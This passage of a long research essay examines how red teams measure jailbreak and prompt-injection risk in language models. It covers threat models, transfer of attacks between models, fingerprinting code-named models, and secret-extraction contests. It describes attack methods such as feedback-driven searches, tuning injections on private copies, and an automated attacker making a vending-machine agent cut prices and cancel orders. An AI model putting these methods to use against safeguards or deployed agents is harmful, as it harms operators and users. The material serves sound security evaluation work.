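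*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* models its attacker on an outsider who knows which model they are messaging and can read its text replies. The study first compared two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1. An attacking program ran two methods on all three models, once for each harmful task. One method rephrased the request persuasively and sent it without waiting for feedback. The other used the model's replies to search for better wordings. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful.

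| Model | Persuasion without feedback | Search with feedback | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.42% | 5.02% | 2.72% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 8.52% | 5.76% |
| Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 8.75% | 8.19% |

What attackers learn during an attack helps them greatly against Fable 5 but hardly at all against Fable 5.1. A test without feedback would have made Fable 5 look almost unbreakable, although an ordinary user who can read its replies would do 12 times better. Some of that gain may come from extra tries, because each search could test many wordings and still count as one attempt.

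The study also shows that the right figures to use depend on the purpose of the test. Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the searches that got a reply, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% and 10.1%. A researcher who wants to know how well each model's training resists persuasion once the model replies should use those rates. A company estimating what attackers will achieve should use the lower rates that include empty replies, since an attacker gains nothing from them.

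The attacking program reached the models through their ordinary programming interface, without the system prompts, output filters and monitoring of a finished product. Its results therefore apply best to someone building software on these models. Attackers working through Anthropic's own apps would probably succeed less often.

### If the threat model is wrong

The main objection to giving red teams what real attackers would know is that nobody knows exactly what that is. Swire agreed, in a reply to Shostack, that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack. A company that wants a good result also has a reason to assume that attackers know little. It could hide the filter's design from its red team, call the test realistic and advertise the low success rate.

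Even an honest company may overlook a group with an unusual motive. Anderson recalls that in the early 1990s the broadcaster Sky scrambled the channel that showed *Star Trek*. Students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they worked hard to break the system. A threat model that listed only commercial pirates would have left out these students.

Attackers also improve, and the realistic attacker assumed in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* was out of date before the study was finished. The study used one open model to write the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but some months later that model was no longer the strongest available. A newer one attacked Fable 5.1, so part of the higher success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 may be due to a better attacker.

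Supporters reply that full disclosure also assumes a threat model. A company that explains its filters to testers but withholds the weights has also guessed what attackers will have. Writing the guess down lets others challenge it. For example, if an advertised success rate depends on nobody learning how the filter works, a customer can ask how many employees and contractors already know.

Organisers can also reduce the harm from wrong guesses by assuming that attackers will learn anything that is easy to find out during the product's lifetime, and by repeating the test when better attack tools appear. The bank could test Larch with two similar groups, one that knows the filter's design and one that doesn't. The gap between their success rates would show roughly how much protection secrecy provides, and the higher rate would indicate what the bank should expect after a leak.

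If the bank can afford only one group, the Common Criteria procedure suggests briefing it fully and recording which facts each attack depended on. Suppose the group finds the two-week attack on Larch's filter, and the bank scores it at 16 because it requires knowledge of a secret design and nobody has found a way to do it without that knowledge. If the design leaks a year later, the bank can subtract the 7 points for knowledge and see, without a new test, that the attack is now within reach of a Basic attacker and that it should fix the flaw.

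## Whether attacks built on one model work on another

Secrecy about Larch, the imaginary bank's assistant, protects the bank only against attackers who need access to Larch to develop their attacks. If attacks built on public models also work on Larch, outsiders can prepare in advance and succeed on their first attempt. How often attacks transfer between models therefore matters to all four positions.

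In a held-out test, attackers can only practise on surrogate models. Hiding the target changes the result little if their attacks transfer well to it, but if transfer is poor, few attacks will work even on a target that is easy to break, and it will look safe. Poor transfer also makes the target's name more useful to attackers, because they can look up attacks that worked on that exact model instead of relying on general ones. Supporters of full disclosure can argue that poor transfer makes direct study of the target essential. Anyone who writes a threat model for planted prompt injections also has to estimate how much attackers gain by practising on models they can buy.

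### Measuring transfer

Researchers usually collect attacks that worked on one model, the source, and run them unchanged on another. The transfer rate is the share that also work on the second model.

This rate depends heavily on direction. Suppose attackers choose from 1,000 possible prompts. Ten of these break a robust model, 200 break a weak one, and eight break both. Attacks found on the robust model then work on the weak one 80% of the time (8 out of 10), while attacks found on the weak model work on the robust one only 4% of the time (8 out of 200). In general, if *P*(A) and *P*(B) are the shares of prompts that break models A and B, and *T* is the transfer rate, then

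*T*(A→B) / *T*(B→A) = *P*(B) / *P*(A)

The number of shared prompts cancels out when the transfer rates in the two directions are compared. Attacks will therefore transfer better from strong models to weak ones than from weak to strong, even if the strong model's flaws are no deeper or more general than the weak one's.

Chance also affects the result, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts against three models. The organisers scored entries with the models' randomness turned down as far as possible, but they still found at least 6,000 prompts that worked only some of the time. Suppose an attack works on 60% of tries on the model it was built on and 45% on another. A single try on the second model will probably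 fail, even though the attack works three-quarters as often there as on the first. Researchers should therefore rerun attacks several times on both models and compare the success rates.

### From altered pictures to strings of text

The first evidence of transfer came from image classifiers. In 2016 Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow showed that attackers could train a surrogate model on a target's answers, use it to design altered pictures, and often fool the target with them. Liu and colleagues found in the same year that an altered picture often made a second classifier give some wrong label, but rarely the particular label the attacker wanted. A prompt injection usually has to trigger one particular action, so it resembles the harder task of producing a particular wrong label.

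Language models may share weaknesses because their developers train them on similar text and teach them to follow instructions in similar ways. Dziemian and colleagues suggest this explanation for 63 nearly identical attacks that one participant submitted to their prompt-injection contest. Together, the attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) made transfer a central question for language models. Its method adds a string of text, often gibberish, to a harmful request and uses gradients to adjust the string until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Researchers came to believe that a string tuned on one model would work on others.

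Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested that belief on 13 open models and found inconsistent transfer. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were extremely hard to break, even with strings tuned directly on them. Models trained only on example answers looked safe because they refused a range of plain harmful requests, but the strings broke them easily. Most strings tuned on this weaker group also worked on harmful requests from new subject areas, so an attack can work across many requests without transferring to other models. Schaeffer and colleagues reported a similar failure to transfer in 2024 with pictures designed to jailbreak models that accept images.

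Attacks transferred poorly partly because the search program optimized for an exact opening phrase in the source model's reply, although many other openings would have been just as harmful. It also optimized for trivial features of the source model's replies that vary between models, such as whether a heading is in bold. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) relaxed these requirements in *Guiding not Forcing*. They tuned their attacks on Llama-3-8B with 20 harmful requests and tested them on 200. The average success rate on seven other models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%.

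The gain varied widely among the seven models. On Vicuna, an old and weakly protected model, success rose from 17.8% to 88.2%, but on GPT-4 it rose only from 5.8% to 13.5%. On the source model itself, Llama-3-8B, it rose from 31.5% to 85.2%. The ratio of the average success rate on the other models to the rate on the source was 0.58 for the old method and 0.59 for the new one, so by that measure the attacks became stronger everywhere without becoming more transferable. But when Yang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B as the source, the ratio rose from 0.40 to 0.64, so the new method probably improved transfer in some cases.

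### The Arena's replay experiment

The largest experiment on transferring prompt injections between models used attacks written by people. Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks from their contest for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on the 13 contest models and on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that answers without extended reasoning. Four of the 15 models could not read images, so each of those four received only 2,449 attacks.

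| Target | Share of replayed attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Kimi K2 without extended reasoning (not in the contest) | 35% |
| Kimi K2 with extended reasoning | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (not in the contest) | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

These rates are far higher than those in the contest, where attacks on the most vulnerable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded on 8.5% of attempts. The contest figures include every failed draft, while each replayed attack had already worked at least once.

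The results also depended on where an attack came from:

| Model on which participants found the attacks | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% when rerun | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | At least 12% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

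Dziemian and colleagues conclude that attacks able to overcome strong safety training exploit more basic weaknesses, while attacks on weak models often rely on simpler tricks. The direction of transfer alone is not enough to show this. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as easy to break as Opus in the contest, so by the formula above, attacks should transfer about 17 times as well from Opus to Gemini as in the other direction.

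The results for Gemini 3 Pro are better evidence, because participants could not tune their attacks on it. Attacks found on Opus worked on it at least 44% of the time, compared with 16% for the whole collection, which suggests that they were more general. But they came only from the minority of scenarios in which someone had broken Opus, and those scenarios may be easier on every model. A fair comparison would match attacks from the same scenarios. With only 44 attacks, each rate also has a margin of error of up to about 15 percentage points.

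Participants could also reuse attacks across models. Someone might break Gemini, adjust the wording until it also broke Opus, and submit both versions. The second would count as an attack found on Opus, although the participant had developed it on both models. This could make the measured transfer rate higher than if attackers had practised on only one model.

Failed reruns bias the result in the opposite direction. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time on the model where participants had found them, but many reruns failed. A 44% success rate on another model may therefore be close to the rate on the original model.

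The organisers relied on poor transfer when they released 95 attacks on Qwen to the public. All 95 had failed on every closed model, so publishing them should do little harm to users of those models. But each attack was tried only once per model, so some may still work occasionally.

### A held-out test of Claude Opus 4.5

Participants in the contest could query Opus, and they broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If the organisers had instead let them practise only on Qwen3 VL and then tested the 276 finished attacks on Opus, at most one would have worked, allowing for rounding. The organisers could then have announced that Opus resisted more than 99% of attacks.

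The two results are consistent. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus, and 0.5% succeeded. At that rate, 276 attempts would produce only one or two successes. A held-out test can correctly show that a single attack rarely works and still mislead readers about what persistent attackers could achieve. In the real contest, participants had more tries and could learn from the replies, and the experiment doesn't separate these two advantages.

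The organisers' choice of surrogate could also make the same held-out target look almost unbreakable or clearly vulnerable. If participants had practised on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is made by the same company as Opus and is much harder to break than Qwen, at least 18 of their 150 attacks would have worked on Opus.

Using every other model as a surrogate doesn't solve the problem, because most of the attacks come from weak models. About 67 of the 2,679 attacks replayed on Opus worked. At least 22 of those had been found on Opus itself, which leaves at most 45 successes among the 2,635 attacks found on other models, or 1.7%. Attacks found on Sonnet made up only 6% of those 2,635 but at least 40% of the successes among them.

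Organisers who want a meaningful score on secret models should let entrants practise on at least one model that is hard to break. Attacks in Singapore's Global Challenge carried over well to the secret models, perhaps because entrants had practised on the hard-to-break Llama-2-7b.

### Jailbreaks carried from open models to closed ones

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison between replaying an attack and querying the target. The researchers used a program that wrote attacks, received a judge's score for each reply and tried again, up to 100 times for each of 50 harmful tasks. They ran it separately on four open models, then replayed successful attacks from each model on the other three. An attack succeeded if the judge gave the reply at least 4 out of 5 for harmfulness.

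| Source of the attacks | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20B | Llama-3.1-70B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed from Qwen3-8B | – | 16% | 64% | 2% |
| Replayed from gpt-oss-20B | 82% | – | 70% | 24% |
| Replayed from Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 8% | – | 6% |
| Replayed from gpt-oss-120B | 70% | 72% | 46% | – |
| Program that could query the target | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

A tester who relied on attacks built on Qwen3-8B would have found that only 2% of them worked on gpt-oss-120B. When the program could query gpt-oss-120B, it succeeded on 90% of tasks. Extra tries explain some of the difference. But ten independent tries with a 2% chance each would succeed at least once only 18% of the time, and the program succeeded on 40% of tasks within ten tries. The remaining gap presumably comes from feedback and from attacks suited to gpt-oss-120B.

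Related models seem to share flaws. Few attacks built on Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-70B worked on gpt-oss-20B, but 72% of those built on the larger gpt-oss model did. Model family mattered much less in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, perhaps because they had chosen prompts that worked on several models.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues then took 40 attacks that had received the highest possible score on gpt-oss-120B and replayed them on five closed models:

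| Closed model | Scored at least 4 out of 5 | Scored 5 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% | 5% |

The first column is worrying for OpenAI and Google, since people could break their models with attacks found on a free one, without ever querying the targets. OpenAI also makes gpt-oss-120B, so shared training might explain the results for GPT-5, but it can't explain the equally high rate on Google's model. The second column counts only attacks that scored 5, as all 40 had on the source model. Most of the attacks scored lower than that on every closed model. The judge was gpt-oss-120B itself, so the scores could also have been biased towards attacks that suited it.

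The researchers attribute the low attack success rates on the Claude models to Anthropic's safety training. That may be right, but 40 fixed attacks are weak evidence for it. Attacks built on Qwen3-8B succeeded 2% of the time against gpt-oss-120B, which by the same reasoning would have made gpt-oss-120B look even safer than Claude.

### Carrying over a method

The attackers with the highest success rates on unfamiliar models are usually those who reuse a method and write new prompts for each target. One unlucky phrase can make a fixed prompt fail, but attackers who reuse only the method can change the wording.

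Some methods transfer fairly well even without feedback from the new target. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, trained a program to choose promising combinations of harmful requests and known tactics, which a language model then turned into attacks. The program learned from 10,000 tries on one model. The researchers then switched off its learning and used it for 5,000 tries on another. These are the success rates per try for their more aggressive version:

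| Target | Random combinations | Program trained on the other model | Program trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 25.4% | 45.0% |

Training the program on Llama-3-70B, the harder model, worked almost as well on Mistral-7B as training it there directly. When the program was trained on Mistral-7B and used on Llama-3-70B, it lost nearly half its success rate but still did almost three times as well as random choice.

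A more cautious version of the program didn't follow this pattern. It succeeded against Llama-3-70B 18.4% of the time after training on Mistral-7B, and 15.5% of the time after training on Llama-3-70B itself. Training on harder models is therefore not always best, at least for a program that learns slowly. An easier model may help by providing more successes to learn from.

In *AGENTICRED*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) transferred entire attack programs to other models. They had GPT-5 write candidate programs, tested them on small open models and kept the best from each generation. Without further tuning, these programs succeeded on 100% of harmful tasks against GPT-5.1, 88% against GPT-5.2 and 60% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the paper gives both 44% and 48%. Five human reviewers checked a sample of replies, and a majority rejected about 9% of the successes the judge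 had counted, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

The programs are built to query the target, read its replies and use a judge's verdicts to improve their prompts. The closed models were new to the programs but weren't held-out targets, because the programs could query them during the attack. The results therefore don't prove that attacks transfer almost perfectly. If an organiser had allowed no queries, the programs couldn't have worked as designed. Hiding only the model's name would probably have made no difference, since the programs don't need it.

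An attacking model's own ability also matters. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, tested more than 500 pairs of attackers and targets, with up to 25 tries per task. They measured the gap in ability as

δ = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*))

where *a* and *t* are the attacker's and the target's scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. If an attacker scores 62% and its target 80%, δ is about −0.9. Success fell along an S-shaped curve as δ decreased, with a sharp drop once the target became more capable than the attacker. A curve fitted to one family of open models also matched the results for the most capable closed models in the study.

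A low success rate on an unfamiliar model may therefore mean only that the attacker was too weak. AGENTICRED appears to be an exception, because its programs used small, older models to write their attacks and still broke GPT-5.1. This is probably because GPT-5 had designed the programs, so much of the skill was in the procedure rather than in the model that followed it.

### GPT-Red and later GPT models

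*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that early versions of GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, often overfit when they trained against one defending model, settling on a narrow class of attacks. When only the attacker learned and the defender stayed fixed, the attacker became good at breaking that defender but worse at breaking others.

Training against many defenders taught the attacker to look for each one's weaknesses. In one experiment, OpenAI took the attacks found on each of nine defenders and tried them on the other eight. They did not always work, partly because the attacker had become skilled at tailoring attacks to its target. An attacker who can query the target has no reason to write an attack that works elsewhere. Replaying such attacks on a held-out target will therefore underestimate what the same attacker could do if it knew in advance that its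 attacks had to transfer.

Wallace and colleagues also took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on GPT versions it had not trained against, up to GPT-5.2. The attacks worked much more often on earlier GPT-5 models than on later ones, sometimes nearly twice as often. So an old collection of attacks can make a new model look safer than its predecessor, although attackers will also write new attacks.

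Replayed attacks did worse than new ones in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, which it had trained to resist GPT-Red's attacks. When OpenAI replayed the human attacks from the Arena contest on GPT-5.6, none worked. The judge counted one success, but a person found that this was a mistake. OpenAI then let GPT-Red query the model and write new attacks in the same scenarios. It reported a success rate below 4%, which is very low but still matters to a company that runs an agent on thousands of documents a day. OpenAI ran this test without the extra safeguards of a finished product, so real attackers would probably do worse.

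A surrogate can be much closer to the target than another company's model. OpenAI's office had a vending machine run by an AI agent, which took orders and set prices. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. After testing many messages there, it attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals: it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The bank's attackers could build their own copy of Larch, but they would first have to find out which model it uses.

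## How quickly attackers work out what they face

Attackers who know which model Larch, the imaginary bank's assistant, uses can practise on that model in private. In an anonymised test, entrants aren't told the model's name, but they can try to identify it from the target's replies, which researchers call fingerprinting. Depending on the method, one long reply or a few dozen one-word answers are usually enough to pick the right model from a list of known ones. Attackers get no replies from a held-out target, so entrants in CLAS 2024 could only guess which models the organisers had hidden.

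### From replies to a name

The simplest method is to ask the model what it is. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers asked code-named models on the ranking site Chatbot Arena, "Who are you?" From the answers, they traced 64 privately tested models to 10 companies but couldn't identify the companies behind another 14. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that the same question revealed the family or maker more than 90% of the time for every model tested.

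Models asked what they are rarely give their exact version, and some give false answers. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that SOLAR and OpenChat, two open models from smaller developers, said they were OpenAI models. Their developers had probably trained them on text from ChatGPT. An organiser can also put a false name in the system prompt.

Pasquini and colleagues therefore built a tool that works even when the model's answers are false. They looked for questions, or probes, that draw different replies from different models but similar replies from the same model whatever its system prompt. Questions about a model's maker or training data work well. Plainly harmful requests also work well, because different models word their refusals differently and refuse under almost any system prompt.

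The attacker sends eight probes and gives the replies to a classifier trained on the replies of known models, which picks the best match. A false answer can be as useful as a true one for telling models apart. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answers that it is GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answers that it is Phi.

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) used a simpler classifier. Each question requires a one-word answer. When asked to name a smell, most models answer "lavender", but a model that has answered "petrichor" once will probably do so again. Parikh counted how often each of 94 models gave each answer.

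Suppose model A answered "petrichor" in all six of its earlier samples and model B in none. Parikh adds 0.1 to every count so that one unexpected answer can't rule a model out. A new "petrichor" is then 61 times as likely to come from A as from B (6.1 / 0.1). If both models nearly always answer "lavender", that answer does little to distinguish them. The attacker multiplies the ratios from all the questions and picks the model most likely to have given those answers.

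### How many replies it takes

Suppose a contest has 13 models, as many as in the one Dziemian and colleagues analysed, and an attacker thinks them equally likely. Each reply is ten times likelier from the true model than from any of the others, and the replies are independent. After *n* replies, the probability of the true model is

10ⁿ / (10ⁿ + 12)

The probability starts at 1 in 13, or 8%. One reply raises it to 45%, two to 89% and three to 99%.

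Some published results are much slower than this, and others are faster. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 ordinary replies from each of five chatbots. *One Sequence Is Enough* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 models for a list of 294 numbers between 1 and 355, because models produce some numbers, and some transitions between numbers, more often than others.

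| Study | Possible models | What the attacker sees | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 5 chatbots from different companies | 1 ordinary reply | 97.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 4 sizes of one model, Qwen2.5 | 1 ordinary reply | 59.8% |
| Pasquini and colleagues | 42 model versions | 3 replies to probes | 90% |
| Pasquini and colleagues | 42 model versions | 8 replies to probes | 95.3% |
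| Parikh | 94 models | 5 one-word answers | 28.1% |
| Parikh | 94 models | 10 one-word answers | 54.5% |
| Parikh | 94 models | 20 one-word answers | 78.2% |
| Parikh | 94 models | 40 one-word answers | 92.5% |
| Meng and colleagues | 51 models | 1 list of numbers | 92.7% |
| Meng and colleagues | 51 models | 4 lists of numbers | 97.1% |

Parikh's figures don't fit the formula. If five answers identify the right model 28% of the time, each answer should be about twice as likely from the true model as from any other, and ten answers should identify it 93% of the time. They did so only 54.5% of the time. A better approximation is that each answer has about a 6% chance of identifying the model and otherwise provides almost no information. That would give success rates of 48% after ten answers, 73% after twenty and 93% after forty, close to what Parikh found.

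With lists of numbers, by contrast, most of the evidence comes in the first reply. Three more lists cut the error rate only from 7.3% to 2.9%. If each list were independent evidence, I would expect the errors to almost disappear. The remaining errors probably come from confusing closely related models, such as the four sizes of Qwen2.5.

Parikh also ran a test that resembles an anonymised contest. Ten of the models answered through a different hosting company under random code names, and Parikh recorded a guess for each before checking its real name. All ten guesses were right with two answers to nearly all of the 96 questions, and eight were right with just the best twenty questions. Identifying a model this way costs a few cents.

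### What real contests change

The formula assumes the attacker has a complete list of candidates. Several models in the 2025 Arena contest were unreleased, so nobody outside their companies could have collected sample replies. A classifier that wasn't trained on a model's replies may attribute them to the most similar model it was trained on. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's replies to ChatGPT. Pasquini and colleagues added a separate check for models missing from their list, and it was right about 82% of the time.

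Attackers in a prompt-injection contest also can't question the model directly. They write an email or a web page for it to read, and it may ignore any probe they hide there. But they can still see its ordinary replies, which were enough for Sun and colleagues to identify the model when there were only five candidates.

A classifier that identifies a model accurately in the laboratory can be less reliable in a contest with many models. In the leaderboard study, simple classifiers that counted words could tell one chosen model from the rest with more than 95% accuracy, given a suitable prompt. But half of the replies in that test came from the chosen model. Suppose a contest has 22 equally likely models, and the classifier misses 5% of the chosen model's replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Correct flags will then make up 4.32% of all replies and wrong flags 4.77%, so a flag will be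 right only 47.5% of the time. If a second, independent reply from the same model is also flagged, the chance that it is the chosen model rises to 94.5%.

Fingerprints can also fail on new data. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a method that identifies related models by how many tokens, or fragments of words, a service counts in a prompt. The method was perfect in development but recognised only half of the eligible related pairs in held-out data.

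Code names are still useful when a fingerprinting test can reliably identify the models, because visitors who never try to identify them will choose targets without regard to brand. But a few dozen people did most of the attacking in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. If such people identified the models, much of the bias towards famous names could return. Scrambling the code names wouldn't prevent this, because each participant can repeat the fingerprinting test.

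Organisers could check whether participants had identified the models by asking them, at the end, which model they thought each code name stood for. Medical researchers sometimes similarly ask patients which treatment they think they received. If the most active participants guessed no better than chance, the organisers could be more confident that brands had not influenced them.

### Disguising the replies

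Larch's system prompt gives some protection because it changes how the model answers. Parikh found that telling a model it was a helpful assistant lowered identification accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and giving the model an invented name and a friendly manner lowered accuracy by 9 to 16. An attacker could make up for most of this by asking more questions. With 31 questions asked four times each, Parikh still identified 91% to 94% of the models correctly. A bank's instructions would be much longer than one sentence, so they might hide more.

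Pasquini and colleagues tested their tool only with system prompts that its classifier had not seen in training, so their 95% already allows for this kind of disguise. They then considered a defender who knows which probes to expect. The defender replaces any reply that refuses a request or mentions the model's name with either a stock sentence or another model's reply. Either replacement cut the tool's accuracy by more than half.

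But the attackers did about as well when they switched to other kinds of probe. Even with 30 everyday requests, such as rewriting a sentence or summarising a paragraph, they identified the model about 90% of the time. A defender can't block requests like these without making the product useless.

The defender can instead have a second model rewrite every reply, an approach that *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) explores. Sun and colleagues measured how much of the fingerprint survives rewriting, using the same five chatbots:

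| What the second model did | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.8% |
| Paraphrased the reply | 91.4% |
| Translated it into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised it in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so even the summaries revealed a lot about the model. But Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text, so an attacker who didn't know how the organiser had rewritten the replies would probably do worse.

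The kind of rewriting that best hides a model's identity also distorts the results of a red-team evaluation the most. If a second model summarises everything Larch writes, entrants are attacking the two models together. An attack might get a customer's account number out of Larch, but the summary might omit it. The bank would then record the attack as a failure, even though Larch would have revealed the number without the summariser.

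### Models released under code names

Some companies release models to the public under code names before announcing them. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, calls these stealth models. According to its page for one of them, *Ox Alpha*, the provider chose to remain anonymous during the preview.

Several code-named models of 2026 now have known makers. According to a Chinese survey of such releases, 极客公园's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), Pony Alpha was an early version of GLM-5, Hunter Alpha was Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, and Elephant Alpha was Ant Group's Ling-2.6-flash. HappyHorse, a video model, reached the top of a public ranking, and Alibaba confirmed a few days later that it was the maker. The companies or OpenRouter confirmed these identities, and the survey doesn't include how many users had guessed correctly.

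Users had more trouble identifying Ox Alpha, which appeared on 20 August 2026. They examined its error messages and how it split text into tokens, and most at first guessed that it was related to GLM. Within a week the guesses conflicted. A Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Хто стоїть за новою ШІ «стелс-моделлю» Ox Alpha*, describes a later theory that it was an unreleased Microsoft model, as well as two Reddit posts with opposing views on whether it was Chinese.

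The same thing happened in September with Union Alpha. Some users thought it wrote like GPT, while others compared it to GLM, as AI前线 reported in *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭！上线首日跑掉20亿Token，部分网友实测称性能直逼 Astra*. One tester dismissed the community's fingerprinting as rumour.

These cases are much less clear-cut than the laboratory results, probably because users had no sample replies from the unreleased models to compare with and could at best recognise the model's family. Anonymity therefore lasts longest for unreleased models, whose makers also want it most. Knowing the family can still help an attacker, because related models sometimes share flaws.

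### With the name and without it

An attacker who identifies a released model can do most of the remaining work on a private copy, where the target's operator can't see it. Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated this on their own computers with a chat application that could search the web. Their tool sent the application eight questions and identified its model as a version of Phi-3-mini, whose weights anyone can download. They then tuned a prompt injection on a private copy and planted it on a simulated web page, and the application followed the injected instructions.

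The application's owner would have seen only eight odd questions and the final attack. If the model had been closed, the attacker could have bought access from its maker and practised there instead. The demonstration illustrates how an attacker can use the model's name, but it doesn't measure how much the name helps, because it covers one application and doesn't show how often an injection written without the name would have worked.

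Attackers may not need to know the target's name if it answers their queries. In 2017 Brendel and colleagues attacked image classifiers using only the label that each one gave a picture. They started with a picture that the classifier already labelled wrongly and moved it a little at a time towards the picture they wanted to disguise, keeping a change only if the label stayed wrong. To a person, the result looked like the picture they wanted to disguise, but the classifier still labelled it wrongly.

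When a classifier's owner withholds its numerical scores, a label alone doesn't show whether a change has brought the attacker closer to success. In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues made a substitute for the score by adding random noise to a picture many times and counting how often the label they wanted appeared. If it appeared in 30 of 50 noisy copies before a change and 40 of 50 after it, the change had probably helped.

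Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so twenty well-chosen questions can distinguish about a million. Real attacks need far more queries because the questions are less well chosen and the answers are noisy. Text is also harder to adjust than a picture, since changing one word can change the meaning of a whole sentence.

In 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute that an automated attacker with only black-box access can get past the strongest safeguards AI companies have deployed (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*).

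Hiding the model's name is therefore not enough to find out what attackers could do without this kind of feedback. The organiser has to limit the number of queries or withhold the replies, as in a held-out test.

### Forty-four hidden defences

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, that kept the defences secret but not the models' names. Teams first built defences to stop the models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, from revealing a secret six-character string. A defence could include a system prompt, a short filter program and a second language model that edited the replies. The organisers rejected defences that made the model useless for ordinary requests, and accepted 44.

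Other teams then tried to extract the secrets. Nobody told them how any particular defence worked, but they could practise for as long as they liked on copies that contained different secrets. In the scored round, they lost points for each extra chat with a defence and had ten guesses at each secret.

Attackers broke every defence at least once. About 4% of their chats succeeded (5,461 of 137,063), but when a team attacked a defence, it got the secret 51% of the time (in 610 of 1,186 pairings of a team and a defence). Teams held an average of about 116 chats with each defence they tried, so stopping 96% of chats gave a defence's builders little assurance that it was safe.

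Many attackers began by assuming that other teams' defences were much like their own, and Debenedetti and colleagues report that this was usually right. For example, all three winning defences put decoy secrets in the system prompt. Two of the teams that built them also won prizes for attacking, and they already knew that a string that looked like the secret might be a decoy.

This fits Shannon's point that a hidden design adds little security when the enemy has only a few designs to consider. The contest's rules listed the components a defence could contain, which made the design easier to guess. Larch's attackers wouldn't have those rules, but they could make a similar guess, because banks with the same problem are likely to buy or build similar filters.

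The most successful attackers worked out exactly how individual defences behaved, as entrants in watermark-removal contests have also done. They found the decoys and reconstructed the filters' rules from the way replies changed. With some filters, the model's reply could look different when it contained the true secret, so a team could check its answer in the chat without using one of its ten guesses.

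## Systems tested both with and without disclosure

All the attackers in the SaTML contest faced hidden defences, so there was no informed group to compare them with. The organisers of an earlier contest created a comparison by keeping a design secret for three months, then publishing it in March 2006 and letting people attack it for three more months.

Their target was a digital watermark, a faint signal in a picture or recording that a detector program can find but people don't notice. Copyright owners use watermarks to trace copies, and attackers try to erase them without spoiling the picture or recording. A watermark is much simpler than a language model, but its designers face the same choice about secrecy.

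### The BOWS contest

ECRYPT, a European network of cryptography researchers, called the contest Break Our Watermarking System, or BOWS. Participants received three watermarked greyscale photographs and could upload altered copies to an online detector. After each upload they learned whether the watermark was still there and how much the copy differed from the photograph they had received. To succeed, they had to erase the watermark from all three while keeping the quality above 30 decibels (dB), on a scale defined as

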